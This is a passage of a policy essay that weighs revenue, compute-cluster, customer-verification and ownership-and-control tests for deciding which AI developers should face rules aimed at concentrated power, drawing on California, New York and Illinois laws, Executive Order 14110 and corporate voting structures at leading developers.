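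This is a serious gap if the worry is a small group with exclusive access. The laboratory has no customers to ask questions, and it has so few staff that nobody can count on one of them speaking out. The affiliate rule helps only if a richer company controls the laboratory, and a venture capital fund with a minority stake generally doesn't.

A developer with less than $50 million in revenue would fall outside the large tier of H.R. 9925 however much it spent. Anthropic's framework and the trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan would both cover it if it spent more than $1 billion on research in a year. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion and planned to spend it evenly over five years would not meet even those tests, because it would spend only $600 million a year.

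The test correctly covers Anthropic, the leading commercial developer, by a wide margin. Anthropic earned $4.59 billion in 2025, about nine times the revenue threshold. At the end of that year, it had the computing power of about 1.2 million H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second. Running at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in under three days. Yet under the test, Anthropic has the same duties as a developer earning $600 million.

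A retailer might sell $300 billion of goods a year and train a model on 10^22 operations to predict what customers will buy. SB 53's compute test excludes it. A test of $500 million in revenue alone would include it, along with well over a thousand other American companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. That would be far too broad for a law about catastrophic accidents. It would be somewhat easier to justify for a law about power, since AI may give large retailers advantages, but a published plan for preventing biological attacks would do little to help a shopkeeper compete with a retail giant.

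The compute line will also exclude fewer companies as computing becomes cheaper. At 40% of peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours, which cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell to a tenth of that, a large retailer could easily afford to train such a model, and would count as a large frontier developer if it did. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the projection is right, the revenue test will increasingly determine which developers have the full duties.

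The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known efficient laboratory. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. A developer whose models all stayed at that level would have no duties, whatever its revenue. If a later model exceeded the threshold, the revenue test would have to count the revenue of High-Flyer, the hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, to the extent that he controls both companies.

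Enforcing New York's RAISE Act against DeepSeek would be difficult. The law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, but DeepSeek publishes its models for others to run. An American company could offer one to New Yorkers without being its developer, and the developer might have no office or staff in the United States.

Missing DeepSeek may not be a mistake when the danger is concentrated power, because publishing a model gives others access to it and gives customers an alternative to the largest companies. But a government could still direct such a laboratory to keep its next model secret, and no one could predict that from the laboratory's revenue.

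### The case against developer-level tests

The retailer and the laboratory without revenue were familiar problems before California passed its law. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that the governor had convened, sorts possible thresholds into four kinds:

- *Developer-level* thresholds use general facts about a company, such as its number of employees.
- *Cost-level* thresholds use the resources that went into a model, such as training compute or money.
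- *Model-level* thresholds use what the model can do, for example its score on a test.
- *Impact-level* thresholds use the model's effects in the world, for example how many people use it.

The group considered generic developer-level thresholds a poor fit for AI at present. A young company with few staff may build a frontier model, while a very large company from another industry may build only a minor one. The group preferred to use training compute in combination with other measures.

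In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) supported that preference. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, but were giving their own opinions. They argue that the unusual risks of general-purpose models come from the models' characteristics, not their creators, "who vary considerably". They would judge a threshold by how closely it tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how easily a company can tell whether it applies, and how long it stays accurate. A revenue test is clear, but if they are right about where the risks come from, it cannot track those risks closely. They suggest protecting small companies with exemptions and lighter tiers, which is roughly how SB 53 uses revenue.

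The case for testing the model rather than the developer is strong for accidents and misuse, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous whether a large company or a start-up trained it. The case is much weaker for concentrated power, where it matters a great deal who the developer is. A model that might be harmless when any customer can use it could be alarming if only one founder had access. This is a reason to prefer a test of the developer when the concern is power, but the test should measure access and control, which revenue does not track.

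The California group also emphasised that companies should know early whether a rule applies to them, that officials should be able to measure the criterion, and that outsiders should be able to verify it. Revenue does well on the first two, since a company knows last year's total before it starts training. It is harder for outsiders to verify, because private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish their accounts. The public learned Anthropic's exact figures only because the company wanted to sell shares.

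### Choosing a measure of size

The strongest advocates of revenue tests are investors in new companies. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) point out that several companies may contribute to one model, which makes its cost hard to attribute. For example, DeepSeek produced a small model by training Meta's open Llama model on reasoning examples from one of DeepSeek's own models. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, the research behind the examples cost millions, and all the related research at both companies cost about $1 billion. A threshold based on the model's cost could use any of these figures. A revenue threshold avoids this problem, and a company with revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

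They also argue that heavy compliance costs would concentrate the market further, because large companies can bear them more easily. This is a good reason to exempt small firms from expensive duties. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X makes a related complaint about the top tier of H.R. 9925. If only a few organisations qualify as assessors, an established company could keep one on retainer while a growing rival waited months for an appointment. Nobody yet knows how many assessors there would be, but the bill requires annual reports on the assessor market.

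But a company's ability to pay for compliance is not the same as its power, and a16z has a financial interest in where the threshold is set. It makes money when young companies grow, and it was an early investor in Safe Superintelligence, which a revenue test would exempt from the full duties. Appenzeller and Perault suggest that lawmakers might borrow very high thresholds, such as the $550 billion one in a Senate bill on digital platforms, and speak favourably of a Texas proposal that sets the threshold at $100 billion in revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so even one of the world's leading developers would be well below the Texas threshold.

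*Research spending* is the best of the common measures for finding a laboratory before it sells anything. It rises while a developer is still building its model, and the developer cannot cut it much without slowing its progress. Its main weakness is that it exempts developers efficient enough to stay under the threshold. It also depends on definitions that accountants can dispute. The sample wording in Ball and Ramakrishnan covers work on models meant to match or surpass typical human reasoning, so a company that described its project more modestly might claim to be exempt. H.R. 9925 counts all spending on AI development, which avoids the need to judge a project's ambitions but includes ordinary work such as a retailer's inventory forecasts.

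*Market value* reflects what investors expect a company to become, so it could identify a laboratory with no revenue and a modest budget. Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion, would have exceeded a fairly high threshold. However, a private company's value is only an estimate between funding rounds, and public valuations can change quickly. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on one day in January 2025, with no change in its products or customers, after DeepSeek's success made investors doubt how many chips developers would need. A regulator could use an average over a year or two, but would lose some of the early warning.

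The number of *users* is a better guide to dependence and to influence over what people believe. If 300 million people get their news through one company's assistant, a small change to its instructions could affect an election, even if the company charges nothing. But a count of users doesn't show whether they could switch, and it would be close to zero for the laboratory with exclusive access. It also misses people who use a model without knowing it, such as bank customers whose questions go to a developer's system, and nobody can count those who run an open model on their own machines.

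*Headcount* is the easiest figure to obtain and the worst for this purpose. It would rank a supermarket chain far above every AI developer, and could exempt a developer that had replaced its staff with AI.

### Profit as a share of the world economy

All these tests use fixed numbers, which inflation and growth gradually make easier to reach. Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues suggested a relative measure in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, with "extraordinary" defined as a share of *gross world product*, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

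The illustrative schedule works like income tax bands. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company earns $2.4 trillion in profit, or 2% of that output. The company owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the remaining $1,200 billion ($240 billion). The total is about $251 billion, or a little over 10% of its profit.

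This comes closer to measuring economic concentration than annual revenue in dollars does, because it compares a company with everybody else. It is also the only one of these proposals whose obligation grows steadily with size. A developer has no reason to keep its profit just below the next band, since each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

However, companies can easily postpone profit. Despite its rapid growth, Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of its spending on computing. A company could become dominant by reinvesting everything it earned and owe nothing until it chose to slow down. The lowest band could also catch companies for reasons other than AI, since the most profitable technology companies already make close to $120 billion a year, largely from advertising, phones and software.

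O'Keefe and his colleagues meant the clause to spread the benefits of AI, and it does that better than it limits power. The company in the example would keep about $2.15 trillion, along with its models, its chips and its influence over customers and governments. If it also chose which causes received the $251 billion, the people and institutions it supported might become dependent on it.

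## Computing-cluster size as a trigger

A laboratory with no revenue and few staff still needs chips to train and run its models. A rule based on cluster size could apply to such a laboratory while its data centre is under construction, before any model exists. Unlike a test of training compute, the rule could also apply to an organisation that only runs a model it has bought, downloaded or stolen.

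Large clusters are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and tracks them through satellite images and permits. A regulator could therefore learn about a cluster early, even if the owner did not disclose it.

### Where the lines have been

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which appeared in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. They had to disclose its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

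- Its machines were in a single data centre.
- A network of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them, directly or through one another.
- It had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The network condition distinguishes a cluster from a warehouse of unrelated servers. Chips that train one model together constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

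The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, used the same speed and capacity thresholds but did not require the machines to be in one data centre. It would have made cluster operators check their largest customers. SB 53, the law California passed a year later, dropped those duties.

In 2025 governments used similar figures to decide which projects to help. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* offers faster permits to sites that add more than 100 megawatts of electrical load for AI. According to the think tank interface, the European Union plans to help pay for "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

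Two proposals to stop the development of superhuman AI set much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction. The treaty covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips. Countries would have to move these clusters into declared facilities, allow monitoring and keep an up-to-date register of the chips. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) suggests extra verification for clusters at or above 10^18 FLOP/s, including a requirement to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing.

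| Test | Capacity in FLOP/s | Approximate H100 chips | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 | 100,000 | Report to the government |
| SB 1047 | 10^20 | 100,000 | Check large customers |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | 1,000 | Ask remote permission to compute |
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | Accept monitoring in a declared facility |

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly to support a separate limit on training compute. They calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring training, and two years to reach 10^24, the threshold for the ban. Sixteen chips also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, since intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips but may struggle to find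 one with fewer than 100.

### What a cluster on the line can do

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them reach the executive order's main default threshold for clusters, 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% of peak speed, that cluster can train a model at the order's main default threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in about 29 days.

The order and the bill do not specify how precise the numbers in each operation must be. An H100's speed of about 10^15 operations per second is for 16-bit numbers. It handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so if 8-bit operations count, 50,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold. Scher and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by setting an H100's speed at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and by offering an alternative measure that multiplies speed by the number of bits.

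When the order appeared, no site in Epoch AI's data had reached its threshold, equivalent to 100,000 H100s. The first to do so was Colossus 1 in September 2024, ten months after the order. By early June 2026, 24 of the tracked sites had reached it. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, built by SpaceXAI, would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July, 11 times the threshold.

An owner may divide a site among several users, so a site is not always a single linked cluster. The ranking of sites also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. In the same month, Epoch AI called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre and estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If the projection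 for Colossus 2 was right, Horinger has about 77,000 H100-equivalents and would fall below the American threshold.

### How many workers a cluster holds

The best argument for a cluster test is that cluster size still matters after training. If AI systems do the work of staff, the size of an organisation's workforce depends on how many copies of them it can run.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token (a fragment of a word). At two operations per parameter, a token takes 2 × 10^11 operations, and a copy writing 50 tokens a second needs 10^13 FLOP/s. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, so assume a cluster achieves only 10% of its peak. A cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s would run one million copies at once, and Colossus 2 would run about 11 million.

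Other assumptions give very different answers. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test that a competent person might solve in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching the person's pace would take about 10^20 FLOP/s, so the whole cluster would amount to one worker. That requirement is probably on the high side, since o3 was an early reasoning model that used an unusually large amount of computation on each puzzle. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) considers requirements for one human-equivalent AI ranging from 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Even at peak speed, a cluster at the threshold could run 10,000 such workers at the low end of that range and none at the high end.

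Copies also can't be counted as employees one for one, because a copy can work 168 hours a week instead of 40 but may accomplish much less in each hour. If each of the million copies did a hundredth of an employee's work per hour, together they would do the work of 42,000 people (1,000,000 × 168/40 × 0.01). A better model that did a tenth of an employee's work per hour could raise that to 420,000 on the same chips.

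Nobody can convert FLOP/s into a number of staff with much confidence, but comparing organisations is easier. If two organisations run the same model equally efficiently, the one with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies, however much computing each copy needs. The comparison fails when one of them has a much better model, so cluster size can't replace a test of capability.

Even a rough measure of this workforce would be better than headcount. A founder with 20 employees and 100,000 chips might get as much done as a large company. When a company replaces its staff with AI, its headcount falls while its computing capacity probably rises.

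### The landlord and the tenant

The workforce argument assumes that the organisation that owns a cluster decides what the cluster is used for, which is often untrue. Of the 24 sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in early June 2026, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of six and the owner of none. Anthropic was the only listed user of four of those six. These four sites, owned by Amazon and SpaceXAI, together had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than any single site had at the time.

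A test that applies to owners would cover Amazon and SpaceXAI for those four sites but not the company whose models run there. Executive Order 14110 applied to anyone who "possessed" a cluster, and it isn't obvious whether a tenant with a long lease possesses one. SB 1047 put its cluster duties on whoever operated the machines and treated the tenant as a customer.

A cloud company can stop a tenant's work by cutting off its computing, but it cannot use that power to give the tenant's models new instructions. The tenant can direct the models, but only while it has access to the computing. A rule should therefore cover the cloud company if it is meant to address dependence, and the tenant if it is meant to address control of an AI workforce. Registering only the building would serve neither purpose well.

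Outsiders often cannot tell who is renting a data centre. Epoch AI's table names neither the owner nor the user of DayOne Nusajaya, a Malaysian site with an estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling equipment but not its rental contracts, so a regulator would need a law requiring their disclosure.

### Chips in several places

A developer could also stay below a cluster threshold by spreading its chips across sites. If it had 90,000 chips in each of four data centres, it would have 360,000 in total, but none of the four sites would meet the executive order's definition.

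Developers may split computing across sites without intending to evade a threshold. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* says the industry is increasingly focused on training across several buildings and campuses, and it treats Google's sites around Omaha, including Council Bluffs across the river, as one cluster. In early June 2026, Epoch AI put the Omaha site at about 140,000 H100-equivalents and the eastern Council Bluffs site at 92,000. The executive order would have counted only Omaha. SB 1047 would have added the two together if the connection was fast enough.

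The treaty defines a cluster more broadly. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, joined by connections faster than 25 Gbit/s, or networked to work on the same task. The treaty also bars owners from splitting up a cluster or rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

Even a broad definition of a cluster, however, is too narrow for measuring an AI workforce. Copies of a model can work on separate tasks in different countries and exchange only short messages, much as employees do by email. The network condition makes sense for training but not for counting workers. To count them, a regulator should add up all the computing an organisation directs, owned or rented, including that of its affiliates. The threshold would then measure organisational size, using computing instead of revenue.

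### Which way the number should move

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, which is almost an elevenfold increase over two years. A fixed threshold that only the largest site meets today will soon cover many ordinary ones.

A threshold in megawatts would become outdated more slowly than one in computing capacity. The record for power doubles every ten months, or grows about 2.3 times a year, compared with 3.3 times for computing, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. For the same reason, a megawatt threshold would become a less and less reliable guide to how much a site could do.

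Scher and colleagues want their threshold to fall over time. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. To keep covering clusters that can train equally able models, a threshold of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 11,000 after two years. Their own threshold of 16 chips would fall below two, and monitoring might eventually have to extend to home computers. They find that prospect unacceptable, which is one reason they also propose restricting research into better algorithms.

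Limiting hardware may not slow that research much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past innovations researchers could have developed under caps on an organisation's hardware or on the total operations it could use in a given period. It concluded that such caps alone were unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically.

A falling threshold suits dangers that depend on what a model can do, such as helping to make a weapon. Concentrated power depends more on what one organisation has compared with everyone else. If every company and ministry can run a million copies of a model, the first to do so has lost its advantage. A threshold for concentrated power should therefore probably rise as the industry grows. One set at a tenth of the largest site's capacity, for example, would have risen from 10,000 H100-equivalents in September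 2024 to about 110,000 in July 2026.

A relative threshold would not help a small opponent such as the township of Saline. Lawmakers who want one cluster threshold for both weapons and concentrated power will have to decide which danger it should track, because it would need to fall every year for weapons and rise every year for concentrated power.

### Whose work the chips do

Most copies of an AI model running in a large commercial cluster are doing work for customers, such as summarising a hospital's records or writing a bank's software, so the developer's chief executive can't count them all as staff.

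Suppose one developer has 300,000 chips and uses 270,000 of them to serve the public, while another has 60,000 and uses all of them on projects its founder has chosen. A threshold of 100,000 chips would cover only the first, even though the second has twice as much computing for its own purposes (60,000 chips against 30,000).

The first developer could redirect its chips to its own work, so the total still measures capacity it might use later. But it would have to turn away customers, who would notice, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. Customers provide some restraint that the founder with a private cluster doesn't face. The most useful figure is therefore the amount of computing an organisation spends on its own work, with total capacity as a measure of how quickly that amount could grow.

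### Checking customers and reporting use

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the United States require companies that rent out AI computing to verify who their customers are, as banks must. Providers would identify customers who used more than a certain amount of computing, keep records, and report those who matched a profile the government considered high-risk.

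The threshold would apply to the total number of operations a customer used across all of one provider's sites. Providers can calculate this total from the chip-hours they bill, so they would not have to inspect the customer's data or code. Officials would revise the threshold regularly. Egan and Heim also point out that a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip after exporting it.

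A customer might still divide its work among providers. If it rented 25,000 H100s from each of four companies for 29 days, it would use 10^26 operations, but each provider would see only a quarter of them. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and the government. They also suggest that the scheme might extend to large companies that use their own chips. Otherwise, it would miss a founder with a private cluster.

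SB 1047 would have put a version of this into law. When a customer used enough computing to train a model the bill covered, the cluster's operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records of these checks for seven years. The penalty for a first violation would have been at most $50,000, the cost of renting 100,000 H100s for 15 minutes at $2 per chip-hour. The state could also have sought a court order or damages.

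The digital-rights group EFF (2024) objected to an earlier version of these rules on privacy grounds. The final bill let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of information identifying an individual. A high threshold also limits the intrusion, since very few individuals rent enough computing to train a frontier model.

These schemes focus on training. Egan and Heim leave computing for large-scale deployment out of their proposal, though they say later rules might cover it. SB 1047 went somewhat further, because its trigger was the amount of computing a customer used, so it could cover a customer who only ran models.

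Two of the proposals address how owners use their chips. Aguirre would have the custodian of a cluster report the total computation it performs. He also suggests an illustrative limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on running AI, but the limit applies to a single series of outputs, so an owner running many separate copies might stay within it. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. Their treaty would let people continue running existing models, because its purpose is to prevent more dangerous ones. They say controlling the use of existing models would need more invasive measures.

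To help track concentrated power, a report would have to divide an organisation's chip-hours into training, work for customers and work for itself. The owner of a rented cluster could supply the total but usually not the purposes, so the organisation renting it would have to report those and an auditor would have to check them. The organisation's work for itself would be the hardest to verify, because a developer could set up an affiliate and call it a customer.

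Rules for overseeing computing can also concentrate power. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. Some operators compete with their customers, as SpaceXAI does with Anthropic, and an operator that learned a rival's plans and could readily stop them would be in a stronger position. A law could reduce this danger by requiring that sensitive reports go only to a regulator and that a court approve any non-emergency shutdown.

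The treaty would give much of the power to governments. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its executive council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the system. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised computing and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligent system. That comparison may justify close monitoring of the largest clusters, but it's a weaker reason to monitor someone with 17 chips, who is very unlikely to gain that control.

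## Ownership and control as a trigger

Scher and colleagues warn that one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligent system. Their worry is about who gives the orders, which a developer's revenue and chips don't show. Share registers and company filings look more promising because they name people. The main difficulty in setting an ownership threshold is deciding what it should be a percentage of.

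### Money, votes and control

An *equity share* is a claim on part of a company's value. A *voting share* is a fraction of the votes at shareholder meetings, where the most important decision is usually who becomes a director. In a simple company each share has one vote, so the two fractions are equal. Many technology companies instead give their founders shares with ten votes each. If everyone else's shares have one vote, a founder who owns a fraction x of the company has 10x/(1 + 9x) of the votes. That is more than half when x exceeds 1/11, so a founder who owns a little over 9% of the company can win every ordinary vote.

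The name on a register may belong to a trust, a relative or a shell company. Laws therefore often focus on *beneficial owners*, the people who really benefit or decide. US securities law, for example, treats anyone who can direct a share's vote or sale as a beneficial owner. New York's transparency law for limited liability companies covers anyone who exercises substantial control or owns or controls at least 25% of the ownership interests, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *A Guide to the New York LLC Transparency Act* (2024). The federal reporting rules that the New York law borrowed from would have helped identify the people behind private AI laboratories, but Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* notes that they now exempt all US persons.

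Control is harder to define in a statute. Under the US Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it has 25% or more of any class of voting shares, if it controls the election of most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it exercises a controlling influence over management. The law presumes no control below 5% of the votes. Between 5% and 25%, the Federal Reserve looks at board seats, shared executives and business dealings, and tolerates fewer of these ties as the stake grows.

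California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 use control to decide which affiliates' revenue counts toward a developer's total, but neither sets a percentage of votes that counts as control. If lawmakers adopted the banking figure, a laboratory with no revenue would count as a large developer as soon as a rich company held a quarter of its votes. If control required a majority, the same company could hold 49% without changing the laboratory's duties.

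Foreign-ownership review relies on judgement rather than a numerical threshold. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of officials who can recommend that the president block a purchase, asks whether a foreign investor could decide important matters for a company. It considers votes, board seats, special shares, contracts and informal arrangements, even if the investor has never used them. For companies with sensitive technology, it can also review a small stake that brings a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. This approach comes close to measuring the kind of control that matters for concentrated power. But a review can take three months or more, and the process doesn't cover an American founder with the same powers.

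### What Berle and Means found

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means classified the 200 largest American companies outside banking by who could choose the directors. Majority shareholders controlled only about 11% of these companies. In 44% of them, which held 58% of the 200 companies' combined wealth, no shareholder owned enough to influence the choice, and the managers in effect chose their own successors. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, owned about a third of one per cent of its shares.

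In another 21% of the companies, someone controlled the business through what Berle and Means called a *legal device*, such as non-voting shares or a chain of holding companies. The bank Dillon, Read controlled Dodge Brothers, a $130 million carmaker, with an investment of less than $2.25 million.

A threshold based on equity alone therefore fails to identify anyone when managers control the company, and it may wrongly identify investors who have no control when a legal device separates equity from voting rights.

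Later research qualified the view that public companies have scattered owners. The economist Clifford Holderness found in 2009 that 96% of a sample of American public companies had at least one shareholder with 5% or more. But a shareholder of that size does not necessarily control the company. In Microsoft's recent filings, the only shareholders above 5% are Vanguard and BlackRock, which mostly invest other people's savings in funds that track the market. A 5% threshold would cover both, but Microsoft's executives and directors decide what it does with AI.

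### Who controls the main developers

At most of the other leading developers, control comes from legal devices of the kind that Berle and Means described.

| Developer | Who has the decisive rights | Their share of the equity | Who a 25% equity test would name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with over 60% of votes | About 13% | Nobody |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of votes | A little over 10% together | Nobody |
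| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | About 26% in October 2025 | The Foundation and Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% of votes, and a trust that elects four of seven directors | About 10% for the founders, none for the trust | Nobody, on reported stakes |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | About 40% of SpaceX before it listed, on press estimates | Musk, probably |

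In *Who Will Control AI?*, written for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, Renta (2025) argues that a few individuals, not just a few companies, may control the future of AI. Her clearest case is Zuckerberg, who can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined. She also says Page and Brin hold 90% of the votes at Alphabet, but that is probably their portion of only the shares that carry ten votes each. A voting threshold would readily identify Zuckerberg, and would identify Page and Brin if the law combined the votes of allies. It would reveal less about who directs Google's AI from day to day, because neither founder has been chief executive since 2019.

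OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 as a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the equity and Microsoft about 27%, and later funding rounds have presumably diluted both. An equity test would have treated the two almost identically, though only the Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors. A control test would identify the Foundation but would not settle who controls it, since it has no shareholders and its directors choose their successors. When the new structure began, nearly all of those directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise.

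xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Musk. A threshold would find him only if it looked past the AI business to the parent company. Even then, a register of AI owners would not record that he also controls a satellite network and a social media platform, which may add as much to his power as the models do.

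The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares when it listed in November 2026, so it now has far more owners. But its prospectus also created a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Founder LLC holds that share, and each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the founders' combined stake at about 10%, so four founders with roughly 6% of the equity can outvote all other shareholders on these matters. Issuing more shares would not weaken the founders' control, because the prospectus fixes their voting power regardless of what they own, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting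 rights* explains.

However, the founders cannot choose most of the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could still overrule the trust. The founders also influence who joins the board. Stock-exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls most of the seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the committee.

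This arrangement can end if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A 450-day transition begins, and the company then cancels the founders' special share without paying for it. An equity threshold would capture none of these changes, because the founders' wealth doesn't come from the share that carries the votes.

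### The 5% and 50% lines in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to disclose their owners from January 2027. California does not, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. In New York and Illinois, training compute and revenue still determine which developers the law covers, and ownership determines only whose names those developers must disclose.

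The ownership share that triggers disclosure depends on whether the developer is publicly traded. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), section 1428 of the state's business law, requires a privately held developer to list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only those who own 50% or more. The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, in the version that passed the chamber where it began, uses the same percentages. Disclosure statements last two years under the New York law and one year under the Illinois bill, unless ownership of the model or other reported facts change sooner.

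Anthropic went public six weeks before the New York duty takes effect, so its first statement will follow the 50% rule. That rule leaves out Amazon and Google, which each own more than $100 billion of its shares, at least 6% of the company, and would have been named if Anthropic had stayed private. Founder LLC will be named if the law counts votes as an "interest", because it holds 50.1% of them. If an interest means a claim on the company's value, Anthropic has no owner to report. The trust that elects most of the board has neither ordinary votes nor a financial claim, so it seems likely to be left out under either reading.

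OpenAI may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, and will begin under the 5% rule. Its statement will have to include any investor still above 5%, but need not mention that the Foundation appoints the board.

Asking less of public companies is sensible because federal securities rules already make large holders of their voting shares identify themselves. Those rules are less useful when a partner holds non-voting shares and gets its influence from a cloud contract. The two states could close most of this gap by asking developers to name anyone who can elect a director, veto a major decision or cut off the developer's computing, regardless of what that person owns.

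The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. Anthropic earned that much about every half second in the third quarter of 2026. But the law also forbids a developer to operate in the state without a current statement, which may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but neither law clearly requires it to publish the owners' names.

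### The case for asking who is in charge

The best argument for an ownership criterion is that somebody has to choose an AI system's objective. *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (Kasy, 2025) describes AI as the construction of systems that maximise a measurable objective. A social media feed might maximise the time people spend on it, and a hiring system might reject applicants who seem likely to join a union. Kasy, an economist, thinks most controversies over AI come from disagreement about the objective, not from machines failing to achieve it. He argues that the owner's values enter language models most explicitly during the later stage of training, when the developer rewards answers it likes.

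Kasy argues that the people who control data, computing, expertise and energy choose AI's objectives. Owning shares is one way to control these resources, but a contract or a scarce skill can also be enough. His argument therefore supports a rule based on control more strongly than one based on ownership.

Ownership still matters when people inside the company resist a scheme. Suppose a controlling shareholder wants a model's instructions changed to favour a political ally, and the chief executive refuses. The shareholder can replace the directors, who can appoint a chief executive willing to make the change. If nobody has that power, the refusal may be final. Control by one person is therefore a sign that a small group could seize power, particularly if the company also has exclusive access to a very capable system.

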